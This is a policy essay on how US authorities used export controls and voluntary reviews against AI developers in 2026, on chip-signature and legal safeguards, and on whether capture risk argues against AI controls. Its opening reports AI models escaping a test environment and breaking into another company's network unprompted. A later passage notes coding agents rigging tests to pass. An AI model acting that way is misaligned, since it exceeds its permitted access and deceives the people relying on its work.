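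Events in July made it hard to dismiss the fear of AI hacking as a pretext. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the network of another company, Hugging Face, without being instructed to. Anthropic then confirmed that its own models had done the same kind of thing three times. These incidents can't justify a decision taken in June, however, and they involved models acting on their own rather than users getting around safeguards.

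The case for this particular measure is weaker. Anthropic repeated the Amazon test on eight other models, including small and older ones, and reports that every one could produce the same demonstration. It then trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic had an interest in these results. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If these claims are accurate, the government could have asked for a better filter and allowed a few days to build it, instead of resorting to a worldwide shutdown.

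Mishcon de Reya's lawyers point out that Anthropic had promoted these models as exceptionally dangerous and then called the bypass trivial. The two claims are compatible if, as Anthropic says, the bypass exposed only routine abilities and left the dangerous ones blocked. But Anthropic had warned governments about the models and should have expected one of them to take the warning seriously.

On the evidence so far, the security concern was probably real, but the restriction was much broader than necessary. Some people suspected the controls were retaliation for the Pentagon dispute, which is possible but unproven. Two facts count against it, since the government lifted the controls in under three weeks and soon asked OpenAI, with which it had no such dispute, to restrict a model too.

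Kessler's testimony also connects the June letter to the testing programme. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessing models was CAISI's job. By his account, a body that Biden founded to study AI risks with the companies' cooperation now supplied the expertise for a power that could take their products off the market. A developer that expects this may be less willing to hand over a model with its safeguards removed.

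### A voluntary review with export controls behind it

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it to only about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of them. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that the government would choose its first customers. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should "become the long-term default". The general release followed 13 days later, on 9 July. That delay was about 7 percent of a six-month lead over competitors, and Anthropic's 18-day delay was about 10 percent. The financial harm was therefore modest, but both companies learned that the government could decide when they released a model and to whom.

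None of this breached the June order. Its disclaimer, section 3(c), provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing requirement for AI models, which limits the interpretation of only that section. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already hold by law, including the power to send is-informed letters. A third prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a company that felt coerced could not sue the government for breaching section 3(c).

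Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's voluntary route. A request backed by that threat works much like a licensing rule. The journalist Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, described the result as a licensing regime that the government officially denies having. The arrangement still differs formally from licensing because a developer can refuse to take part, and the government would then have to issue a new letter and defend it in court, where it might well lose.

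The government finished the detailed framework for these reviews by its deadline of 1 August, according to a White House official quoted in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials went through the framework with companies on 4 August but decided not to publish it. In *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

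Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes parts of the framework, based on accounts from people briefed on it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies share the review, and no single office is in charge.

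The officials who review AI models work in several agencies, but unlike India's states or South Africa's Public Protector, they all answer to the president. Dividing the work among them is therefore less of a safeguard than it may seem, and mostly makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a decision.

There are good reasons to keep part of the framework secret, since attackers could use a published hacking benchmark to choose which models to try. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from both sides of politics had asked for its release. In their letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accept that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished on 13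 October.

Secrecy also makes capture harder to prove, because accusers lack a full public record of the original purpose. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly names its own party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election, so that the committee gets the newest models before the other party does. Nobody has evidence that anything like this has happened. But with the criteria unpublished, the other party might never find out, and if it did, it would struggle to prove that the choice broke the rules.

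The government's control over the market weakens when customers leave, and its foreign rival gains. After the June shutdown, Kahn reports, more businesses began considering open models, which the government cannot shut down by letter and the most capable of which are Chinese. The senators' letter says that the share price of one Chinese laboratory roughly doubled.

### Older regulators with a new subject

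Agencies outside the United States also apply old powers to AI. A 2026 study of twenty middle-power jurisdictions, places with less influence over AI than the United States or China, found that four in five of the bodies governing general-purpose AI existed before they were given that mandate. Legislators seem to prefer extending an existing institution, with its staff, offices and legal powers, over founding a new one.

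The figure is less striking than it sounds. Few governments thought about regulating general-purpose AI before 2023, so any older body that now does so counts as predating its mandate. The study gives no evidence about misuse, and an institution can get a new mandate without a change of controller. The study does suggest that the rules for appointing and removing a regulator's head often date from an earlier and perhaps less important job. If a minister can dismiss the head of a standards office at will, few people will object while the office deals with weights and measures. Once the office also decides which AI models are safe, a later minister has much more reason to use that power.

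### What the next Congress and president will inherit

A new Congress meets in January 2027, and the next president takes office in January 2029. Most of the powers used since 2025 will still be available to both unless somebody removes them.

| Power | What it rests on | How a later government could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing at CAISI | The Commerce Secretary's directions and agreements with five developers | A new instruction from the Secretary |
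| Pre-release review and the NSA's classified threshold | Executive Order 14409 | A new executive order |
| Letters requiring a licence for a model | The 2018 export law and its regulations | An act of Congress, a court ruling or a change to the regulations |
| Supply-chain designations | Procurement laws | Withdrawal of a designation; an act of Congress to remove the power |
| Safety teams and outside auditors | Promises by six companies | A decision by the companies or the president to abandon them |

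The next president could abolish the review process on the first day, as Trump did with Biden's order, but revoking Biden's order did not end the testing it had started. A new president would also inherit NSA staff who know how to run the benchmark, companies used to submitting models, and the government's records of past reviews. The Congressional Research Service warns that holding so many sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract hackers. Those details would also help a president who wanted to pressure a developer.

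Bills that would replace some of these powers are under discussion, but a president who wants to keep the powers can veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Congress can exert influence more easily through funding. Kessler's bureau has asked for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, and Congress could attach conditions to that kind of funding, for example by requiring the bureau to report each letter it sends to an AI company. The senators asked nine questions, including which laws the government relies on when it asks a company to change a model and how a company can appeal.

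The companies' commitments will also outlast the events that produced them. DW reported that Lutnick lifted the June controls after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including proactively looking for security problems. Anthropic says it promised the government expanded access to new models before release, staff to help with testing, and a significant amount of computing power. It presents these commitments as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation, which they partly are. But it announced them on the day the government lifted the restrictions, so it is hard to tell how freely it chose them. A later president could ask for the same help and get it without threatening anyone.

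The newest of the inherited controls is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, within the new Congress's first month.

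Auditors hired by the companies are more exposed to regulatory capture than to capture by a successor, because the companies pay them. The risk from a successor depends on who sees the auditors' findings and who decides what they examine. An auditor who reports only whether a company meets a fixed published standard gives a later president little information to use. If the White House can revise the standards at will and read the full reports, the next president will inherit a way to inspect all six companies without sending in government inspectors.

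## Designing AI controls that a successor cannot repurpose

In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary took two AI models off the market worldwide with one letter. The safeguards that held elsewhere, such as South Africa's two-thirds rule for removing the Public Protector, mostly worked because the ruler needed the agreement of people he did not control. A founder could write a similar requirement for agreement into the firmware of AI chips or into law. Firmware would be harder for a successor to get around, but nobody has yet built chips that could enforce such a requirement.

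### Who has to sign

*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last volume of the project on chips with guarantee processors, proposes that major states or groups of states approve changes to the processor's rules. The factory would put each approver's public key into the processor, which would accept a new ruleset only if every approver had signed it. A government that had just taken power would inherit one key, so it could block new rules but not impose any by itself.

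The drawback of requiring several approvers to agree is that the one most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be. Each extra approver also slows agreement, and the rules may need to change every few months.

The alternative is a vote, in which an update needs signatures from k of the n approvers. This lets the others act when one approver refuses, but it also lets them pass an update that targets that approver, such as a rule that slows only the chips or models its country uses. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason.

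Either way, the keys protect states from one another but leave citizens without protection from their own state. An AI company or an opposition party has no key. Three governments that distrust each other might still sign a rule that lets each decide what its own citizens may compute.

### An example with three approvers

Suppose that each of three approvers has a 0.2 chance of being hostile, meaning that it would sign an abusive rule and block useful ones. If these chances are independent and all three must sign, an abusive rule passes with probability

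0.2³ = 0.008

If two signatures are enough, the probability is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

Both arrangements are less risky than a single key, which carries a risk of 0.2, but unanimity looks far safer. Over four independent changes of government in all three places, the chance of at least one abusive rule is about 3 percent under unanimity and 36 percent if two signatures are enough.

But unanimity makes obstruction much easier. One hostile approver can block every update, and the chance of having at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488. If two signatures are enough, blocking an update takes two hostile approvers, and the chance of having at least two is again 0.104.

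Governments don't turn hostile independently, because a war, an economic crisis or a fashionable ideology can change several at once. Suppose that in a fraction r of cases all three approvers share one fate, hostile with probability 0.2, and that otherwise they are independent as before. An abusive rule then passes under unanimity with probability

0.2r + 0.008(1 − r)

If r is only 0.1, this rises to 0.027, more than three times the original figure. If r is 0.5, it rises to 0.104, so requiring unanimity is no safer than requiring two signatures from independent approvers.

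| | All three must sign | Two must sign |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive rule passes, independent approvers | 0.008 | 0.104 |
| Abusive rule passes, shared fate half the time | 0.104 | 0.152 |
| Updates blocked, independent approvers | 0.488 | 0.104 |
| Updates blocked, shared fate half the time | 0.344 | 0.152 |

Adding approvers is a poor remedy for this. With r at 0.1, a fourth approver lowers the chance of an abusive rule only from 0.027 to 0.021, while raising the chance that somebody can block every update from 0.46 to 0.55. Choosing approvers that are unlikely to change together matters more. Three agencies that answer to the same president are effectively one approver, since r is close to 1, and requiring all their signatures leaves the risk of an abusive rule at about 0.2.

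The example also assumes that hostile governments want the same abusive rule. Rivals often won't, so 0.008 is probably too high for a rule aimed at one of the approvers. It may be too low for a rule aimed at the citizens of all three, because even a fairly decent government might be tempted to sign it.

### What happens when an update expires

Forced updates make a veto dangerous, because in Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme the chips lock when the current update expires. If three independent approvers must all agree to each update, there is a 0.488 chance that somebody could threaten to shut down every AI data centre that uses the devices. A government that had secretly freed its own chips from the device would have even more reason to refuse an update, since only its rivals' chips would stop.

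The proposed remedy is to require fewer approvers to extend the old update than to pass a new one. If any single approver can extend it, the chips lock only when all three refuse, which has a probability of 0.008. If an extension takes two signatures, the probability of a lock is 0.104. In either case, one hostile approver could still block changes to the rules but could not stop the chips alone.

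Easy extensions also make cheating easier. A government could sign a stricter update along with everyone else, then secretly extend the old version for its own data centres, where the chips could not detect that newer rules existed. The chips could report which version they run, but the government might claim that some chips were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that can't sign two conflicting versions, though they leave the details to further research.

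A baseline ruleset, the list of computations a chip always allows, would make all these disputes less serious. If the baseline let small clusters of chips run anything, no group of approvers could censor small models everywhere, and a country that lost a vote could still run whatever the baseline allowed. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be very hard to build into early devices but could perhaps be added later. They also doubt that a major state would accept a baseline that shut it out of frontier research indefinitely.

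Operating licences could also use several keys, so that a chip might run as long as any one of several major states had licensed it. A user would lose access only if all of those states refused, so a hostile government could not shut anyone down alone. But a laboratory that everyone else had good reason to stop could keep running with a licence from one lax government.

### Rules that bind later rule-makers

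Approvers might also agree on a rule about future rules, for example that no update may put a particular country at a disadvantage. For a chip to enforce this, somebody would have to define "disadvantage" so precisely that a program could check any future ruleset for it, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that this is technically feasible. For instance, a compute limit that doesn't mention any company can look neutral but still stop only the one the opposition favours.

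A ratchet, under which rules can only become looser, is much simpler. Designers could get one by making updates optional, because owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. A successor could then never add a requirement to report to a central server. But no one could tighten the rules after discovering a new danger, or make owners fix a security flaw in the original firmware.

Founders who know they can't tighten the rules later have a reason to start with very strict ones. Aarne and Petrie imagine this happening after a major AI accident. The first rules would forbid all computation above a moderate size, and the approvers would add exceptions as they learned which kinds of work were safe. But a ratchet protects only the freedom that people already have when it starts, so a hostile successor could hurt its opponents just by never making exceptions for them.

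### Guardrails in law

Since the hardware isn't ready, the safeguards of the next few years will have to be legal. Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails:

- leave small-scale and non-AI computing out of the controls
- use methods that preserve privacy
- control compute only where it isn't good enough to punish harm afterwards
- regularly review which technologies the controls cover
- attach substantive and procedural safeguards to every control

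The first three limit what a successor receives, and they don't depend on anyone's good behaviour after the handover. An office that has never collected records on small users would have to start from nothing. Regular review is less dependable, because a hostile reviewer can widen the controls as easily as narrow them. Inspectors general, whom Heim and colleagues recommend alongside court review, are less dependable still, because a successor can remove them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

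### Regulators after Trump v. Slaughter

Protection from removal is the safeguard with the best historical record, but the US Supreme Court has now taken most of it away from American regulators. On 29 June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the court ruled six to three that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. The decision overruled Humphrey's Executor, a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on when it created dozens of similar bodies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling formally covers only this commission. But its reasoning applies to any agency that issues binding rules, decides cases or sues companies, and a serious AI regulator would do at least one of these.

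The main exception is the Federal Reserve, the central bank. On the same day, in Trump v. Cook, the court let Fed governor Lisa Cook keep her job while her case continues in the lower courts. The vote was five to four, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Accounts differ on how much the case settled. The Congressional Research Service reads it as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* calls the ruling narrow and stresses that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. A new AI agency would not have such a tradition on either reading.

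The court also left open whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials, including ordinary civil servants. Until it decides, a legislature that wants an independent AI inspector might do better to place the job low in the hierarchy, since protection for a top official almost certainly won't survive.

Congress can still control how an agency acts by requiring Senate approval of appointments, setting general procedural rules, and requiring a quorum or supermajority votes, according to the Congressional Research Service. Suppose a five-member AI commission needed four votes to restrict a model, and the president's party could hold at most three seats. If the president dismissed the two members from the other party, the remaining three would still be one vote short until the Senate confirmed someone new.

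This works only if developers can go ahead when the commission does nothing. If every new model needed the commission's permission, the same dismissals would leave nobody able to grant it, and a president could block the whole industry by nominating no one. A supermajority rule therefore suits a body that restricts models in unusual cases far better than one that licenses all of them.

### Expiry dates for powers and records

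Justice Gorsuch agreed with the decision in Slaughter but pointed out how hard it now is for Congress to take power back from the agencies. A president would probably veto the attempt, and an override needs 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A power with a sunset clause expires unless Congress renews it, so 218 representatives can end it by voting against renewal, whatever the Senate and the president want.

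Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 Senate bill that would set up an AI evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and end it after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Seven years is too long to protect against the next president. If Congress passed the bill in spring 2027, the programme would run until 2034, more than a year after the next presidential term ends. An expiry date in 2031 would be better, because Congress would vote on renewal after the 2030 midterm elections, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms.

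A sunset clause can also end a useful programme merely because Congress is deadlocked, and it restrains nobody if the legislature always votes to renew. Zimbabwe's parliament, for example, kept renewing an inherited state of emergency for ten years.

Records need their own expiry date, because a hostile government with subpoena powers could demand them even if inspectors read them only on the developer's premises. If an authority collects data at a steady rate and deletes everything after 90 days, a president who takes over after eight years gets about 3 percent of what it has collected. However, investigators would also lose older logs that they might need to trace a harm that had developed slowly.

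### Four bills compared

Four current proposals vary widely in how they use these safeguards. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model in an emergency. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from the Democrat Ted Lieu, would require AI companies to maintain a way to shut down their systems and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown.

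Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new department had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. The fourth proposal is a confidential draft that Anthropic showed to members of Congress and that Politico obtained in October. It would let the government block a model only in narrow circumstances, and a federal judge would make the decision (BagheeraAltered, 2026, *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*).

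The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its new Under Secretary for AI Security could raise that threshold but not lower it, so a successor could not extend the law to smaller developers by regulation. But if nobody raised the threshold, the law would still cover more companies each year as training runs grew.

The AI Kill Switch Act initially covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary must update both definitions annually, taking into account any factor the Secretary considers relevant. The Sanders bill would leave the definition of "advanced" AI entirely to the head of the new department, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. Its ban would also cover any system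 that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A secretary who wanted to destroy a particular company could already argue that its best model meets that description.

**Discretion.** Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act require an "imminent catastrophic risk", but the word "imminent" adds little. The bill defines an imminent risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in certain kinds of incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. An order may also apply only to particular people or purposes. This could spare ordinary users when one group is the problem, but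 a hostile Secretary could use it to cut off a political campaign.

The AI Kill Switch Act allows orders only after an incident, but its list of incidents includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. A coding agent that rigs a customer's software tests to pass them might count, and this kind of cheating isn't rare. Companies would also need the means to suspend any user the Secretary identified as posing a risk of "a violation of law". India's sedition law shows how broadly a government can interpret such a phrase.

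Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the narrowest trigger of the four. The draft uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

**Expiry and appeal.** Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without warning if the danger left no time for it. The company could demand a hearing, but the Secretary would run it. Until a final order replaced the provisional one, a court could review it only on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A later Secretary could therefore impose a shutdown like the 18-day one in June, extend it to 45 days, and let the order lapse before a judge had considered the evidence. That would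 use up a quarter of a six-month lead over competitors. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The AI Kill Switch Act has the opposite strengths. A company could go to a federal appeals court straight away, but orders under the Act have no expiry date and stay in force during an appeal. If the company first asked the Secretary to reconsider and got no reply within five days, the request would count as refused. A better law would combine both sets of strengths, with orders that end automatically and need a judge's approval within days. American judges can issue temporary restraining orders within a day when they have to, so requiring approval need not leave a dangerous model running for long.

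None of the bills is known to have a sunset clause for the whole law. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists none for the FRONTIER Act, and the act's ban on certain state AI laws has no end date either. A June draft from the same sponsors had limited that ban to three years, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. The missing end date matters for capture because states are among the few authorities that a president can't dismiss. The act does let state attorneys general receive some reports and sue developers, which preserves part of the protection states provide.

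The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to open their unredacted records at any time to a private verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. This would keep much of the raw data out of government files. But the Under Secretary could control who did the checking by licensing only friendly organisations, or by deciding that a critical one's methods had become obsolete. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government issue subpoenas, conduct audits and inspect sites, and it sets no date for deleting the information it collects. Both bills exempt much of what companies submit from freedom-of-information requests, which would keep it from journalists and competitors, but the next Secretary would still have access to it.

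| | Sanders–Casar bill | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Superintelligence, and "advanced" AI as the department's head defines it | Models above 10^26 operations | Systems above $100 million in compute, redefined yearly | Models posing an imminent risk of mass harm |
| Who decides | Head of a new department | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Federal judge |
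| End of an order | None in the sponsors' summary | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | None | None reported |
| Appeal | None in the sponsors' summary | Hearing first, court only after a final order | Court at once, but the order stays in force | A court decides from the start |
| Access to data | Complete access to laboratories' systems | Licensed verifiers see everything and report to Commerce | Subpoenas, audits and inspections | Registered evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours |

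Anthropic, itself a developer, wrote the draft that a later government would find hardest to turn against a developer. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft may make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Laboratories could also pay their own evaluators, so long as the payment didn't depend on the results, and these evaluators would need only to register with the government. After safety advocates responded angrily, the company said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Moe's warning about insulation applies here, since rules that protect developers from a later government could block proper regulation now. The draft's provision for a judge's approval seems worth keeping, but its weak rules for evaluators don't,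 because they do little against a hostile government and help the industry a lot.

The FRONTIER Act has another safeguard that addresses what happened in June. The act would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An action that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue, whereas nobody can enforce the June executive order in court. But the clause depends on the reason the government gives. A president who still wanted to use export controls could cite foreign espionage instead, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

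The three bills before Congress will expire when its term ends in early January unless they pass first. The sponsors will then have to reintroduce them in a Congress with a Democratic majority, which improves the chances of the stricter ones, although Trump can still veto them. Reintroducing the bills also lets the sponsors change the wording.

### A successor who repeals the safeguards

A president with firm control of both houses could repeal any of these clauses, much as Kenya's new government abolished its regional assemblies. Even signatures on chips would not stop such a president permanently, because a country that can make its own advanced chips could produce new ones without the device, or with only its own key inside.

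The objection is correct, but it applies to fewer successors than it seems to. If Congress had written the AI Safety Institute's purpose into law, Lutnick would have needed a vote to redirect it and might have decided it wasn't worth the trouble. Many governments would misuse a power they inherited but would not put months of political effort into getting it.

When a successor will make that effort, delay helps only if something else can stop them in the meantime. Suppose the next election is 24 months away, and a ruler needs 12 months of unrestricted use of some control to be sure of winning it. A safeguard that takes 6 months to repeal leaves the ruler 18 months, which is enough, but one that takes 15 months leaves only 9. Replacing most of the world's AI chips would take several years, so the requirement for approvers' signatures could easily outlast a presidential term. Aarne and Petrie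 add that other countries would see the new chips coming and have time to respond.

Delay protects much less against harm that happens quickly. An 18-day shutdown can be over before a court hears the case, and a government can copy a list of names in a few hours. For such powers, the safeguard has to work before the order takes effect or the records change hands.

Visibility has a similar limit. A repeal needs a public debate and recorded votes, which warn opponents what a government intends to do before it has the power to do it, whereas an is-informed letter goes privately to one company. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive a copy of every emergency order within three days, though the Secretary would not have to publish a provisional one. But Kenya's opposition could see what was happening to the regions and didn't have the votes to stop it.

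The fourth premise is therefore too strong as a general claim about AI controls. Judges, expiry dates and voting rules can restrain a successor who faces real opposition. If the legislature has to plan for one who doesn't, it should rely more on protections that need no domestic cooperation after the handover, such as deleting records beforehand, leaving abilities out of the chip, and having other countries hold keys.

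## Whether the danger of capture is a reason not to build AI controls

Even if Congress adopted the best of these safeguards, a later president with a large enough majority might remove them and capture the controls. The four premises would then hold to some degree. Legislators who accept that still have to decide whether the risk is worth taking, which depends on how much danger the controls would prevent.

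### The trade-off

A control is worth having if

d > m × h

Here d is how many percentage points the control takes off the chance of an AI catastrophe, m is how many it adds to the chance of lasting misuse, and h is how bad the misuse would be relative to the catastrophe. If d is 2 and m is 1, the control is worth having only if h is below 2, meaning the misuse would be less than twice as bad as the catastrophe.

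Most captures would not count towards m, which covers only lasting misuse. An 18-day shutdown doesn't qualify, even if an official orders it out of spite. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reserves the term extreme risk for "enduring and severe global disempowerment of the majority of people", which is about the right standard for m.

Some opponents of strict controls think a permanent tyranny could be worse than human extinction, since it might cause vast suffering for a very long time. That would put h above 1 even when the catastrophe is extinction. This may seem obviously wrong, because people who live under a tyrant are at least alive and may outlast him, but even a modest suspicion that it is right can change the decision. If you think there is a 90 percent chance that h is 0.5 and a 10 percent chance that it is 20, your average h is 2.45, so you should reject the control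 in the example, even though you think misuse would probably be only half as bad as the catastrophe.

Nobody has a reliable way to measure any of these quantities. The formula is mainly useful for finding out what people disagree about.

### The case for building very little

To stop every dangerous training run in the world, an authority would have to know where the powerful chips are, find out what they are computing, and shut down or seize any used to break the rules. Companies and scientists use the same chips for many kinds of harmless work, so the authority would have power over that work too. Opponents fear that whoever ran such a regime could make authoritarian rule permanent, a risk they consider especially high while democracy is weakening in many countries. Their argument is compatible with milder measures, such as some export controls and a duty on cloud companies to check who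 their customers are.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued similarly in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing and surveillance of AI development would concentrate power in the few organisations that kept full access to the models. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, complains that a handful of companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier. He accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, and he doesn't want openness whatever the risks. He proposes a shared research commons with enough resources to compete with the companies.

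The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more worried about the state. Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that policymakers have moved quickly to restrain AI companies while the government's power to punish those companies has few clear limits. He considers limits on the government equally urgent because that power threatens constitutionally protected expression.

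How convincing this is depends on how likely a catastrophe is, because a control can't lower the chance of one below zero. Suppose a severe global regime has an m of 5. If the chance of catastrophe is 3 percent, d is at most 3, and the regime fails the test whenever h is above 0.6. If the chance is 30 percent and the regime would halve it, d is 15, and the regime passes unless h is above 3. People who expect a catastrophe can therefore accept everything the opponents say about tyranny and still want the regime.

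The opponents reply that confident predictions of doom have a poor record, and that drastic measures can cause disasters too. If a regime had to threaten war against a country that refused to join, it would add to the danger it was supposed to reduce. That risk lowers d, possibly below zero. But past false alarms are weak evidence about AI, because if a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it.

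### The case for a halt

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system for stopping training runs above a set size. Joep Meindertsma, one of the co-authors, founded PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. The paper argues that engineers can estimate the risk of an air crash from past failures, but advanced AI may fail in ways nobody can foresee. Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities finds only the dangers that someone thought to test for, whereas limiting compute prevents the model from being built.

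Their system would include chips with built-in caps and licences, a central registry of each chip's owner and location, and production quotas modelled partly on the American quotas for controlled drugs. Governments could cut violators off from firmware updates, cloud services and even electricity. Regulators would need to be able to revise the limit quickly as algorithms improved, for example by lowering it if a new model matched older ones with less compute.

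Other advocates would go further. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that nobody should be allowed to have more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The ban in the Sanders–Casar bill would apply only in the United States, but it is based on much the same fear.

Almost every part of a pause button would be useful to a successor. A regulator who can quickly lower a limit to keep up with better algorithms can also lower it to stop a rival. A limit of eight chips would bring universities and small companies under the monitors' control. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that such power can be kept within bounds, citing the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, which have 191 and 193 members. Under the chemical weapons treaty, countries have destroyed virtually all the stockpiles they declared.

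These are good precedents for cooperation, but inspection regimes can be repurposed too. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Inspectors with access to the world's data centres would be an even more attractive cover for spies.

A halt also has to work, and Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that theirs depends on political will, international cooperation and technical safeguards that don't all exist yet. Suppose a halt would lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 points if every major country complied, and by nothing otherwise. If there is a 40 percent chance that they all comply, d is 4. But m doesn't shrink in the same way, because a national registry of chips is useful to a hostile government at home whether or not other countries comply. An incomplete system for halting AI could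 therefore bring most of the danger of capture but little protection from catastrophe.

Advocates can answer that building too much control is a less serious mistake than building too little, because a society might later dismantle excess controls but could not recover from extinction. This is a strong reply if people could recover from misuse of the controls.

### If governments will act anyway

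Dean Ball was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and has opposed most AI regulation. He told 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, that attempts to control the technology might "bring about the world that we do not want". By June 2026 he was objecting to the government's lack of rules. In *Leviathan Waking* (2026), published four days after the letter that shut down Anthropic's models, he asks readers to imagine an America with a large drug industry but no drug regulator. Officials there boast that they don't license drugs, until a manufacturer warns them about its own work.

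Ten days later, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball wrote that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had become compulsory licensing in practice. He added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. Ball later joined OpenAI, so he now has an interest in how the government treats AI companies. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he complains that officials imposed worldwide export controls with about 90 minutes' notice.

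Ball also explains why companies give in. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he argues that a new model has only a few months to earn good profits before competition drives prices down, so every week of delay reduces those profits. He adds that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred government-approved companies. A developer under this pressure will usually do what officials ask, even if the officials have no clear legal power to require it.

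People who agree on little else have reached a similar conclusion. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, calls the drug approval process deeply flawed and doesn't want a similar process for AI. He still thinks the informal system may be worse, because a drug regulator has to justify its decisions on technical grounds and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. He wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and limits what regulators can do.

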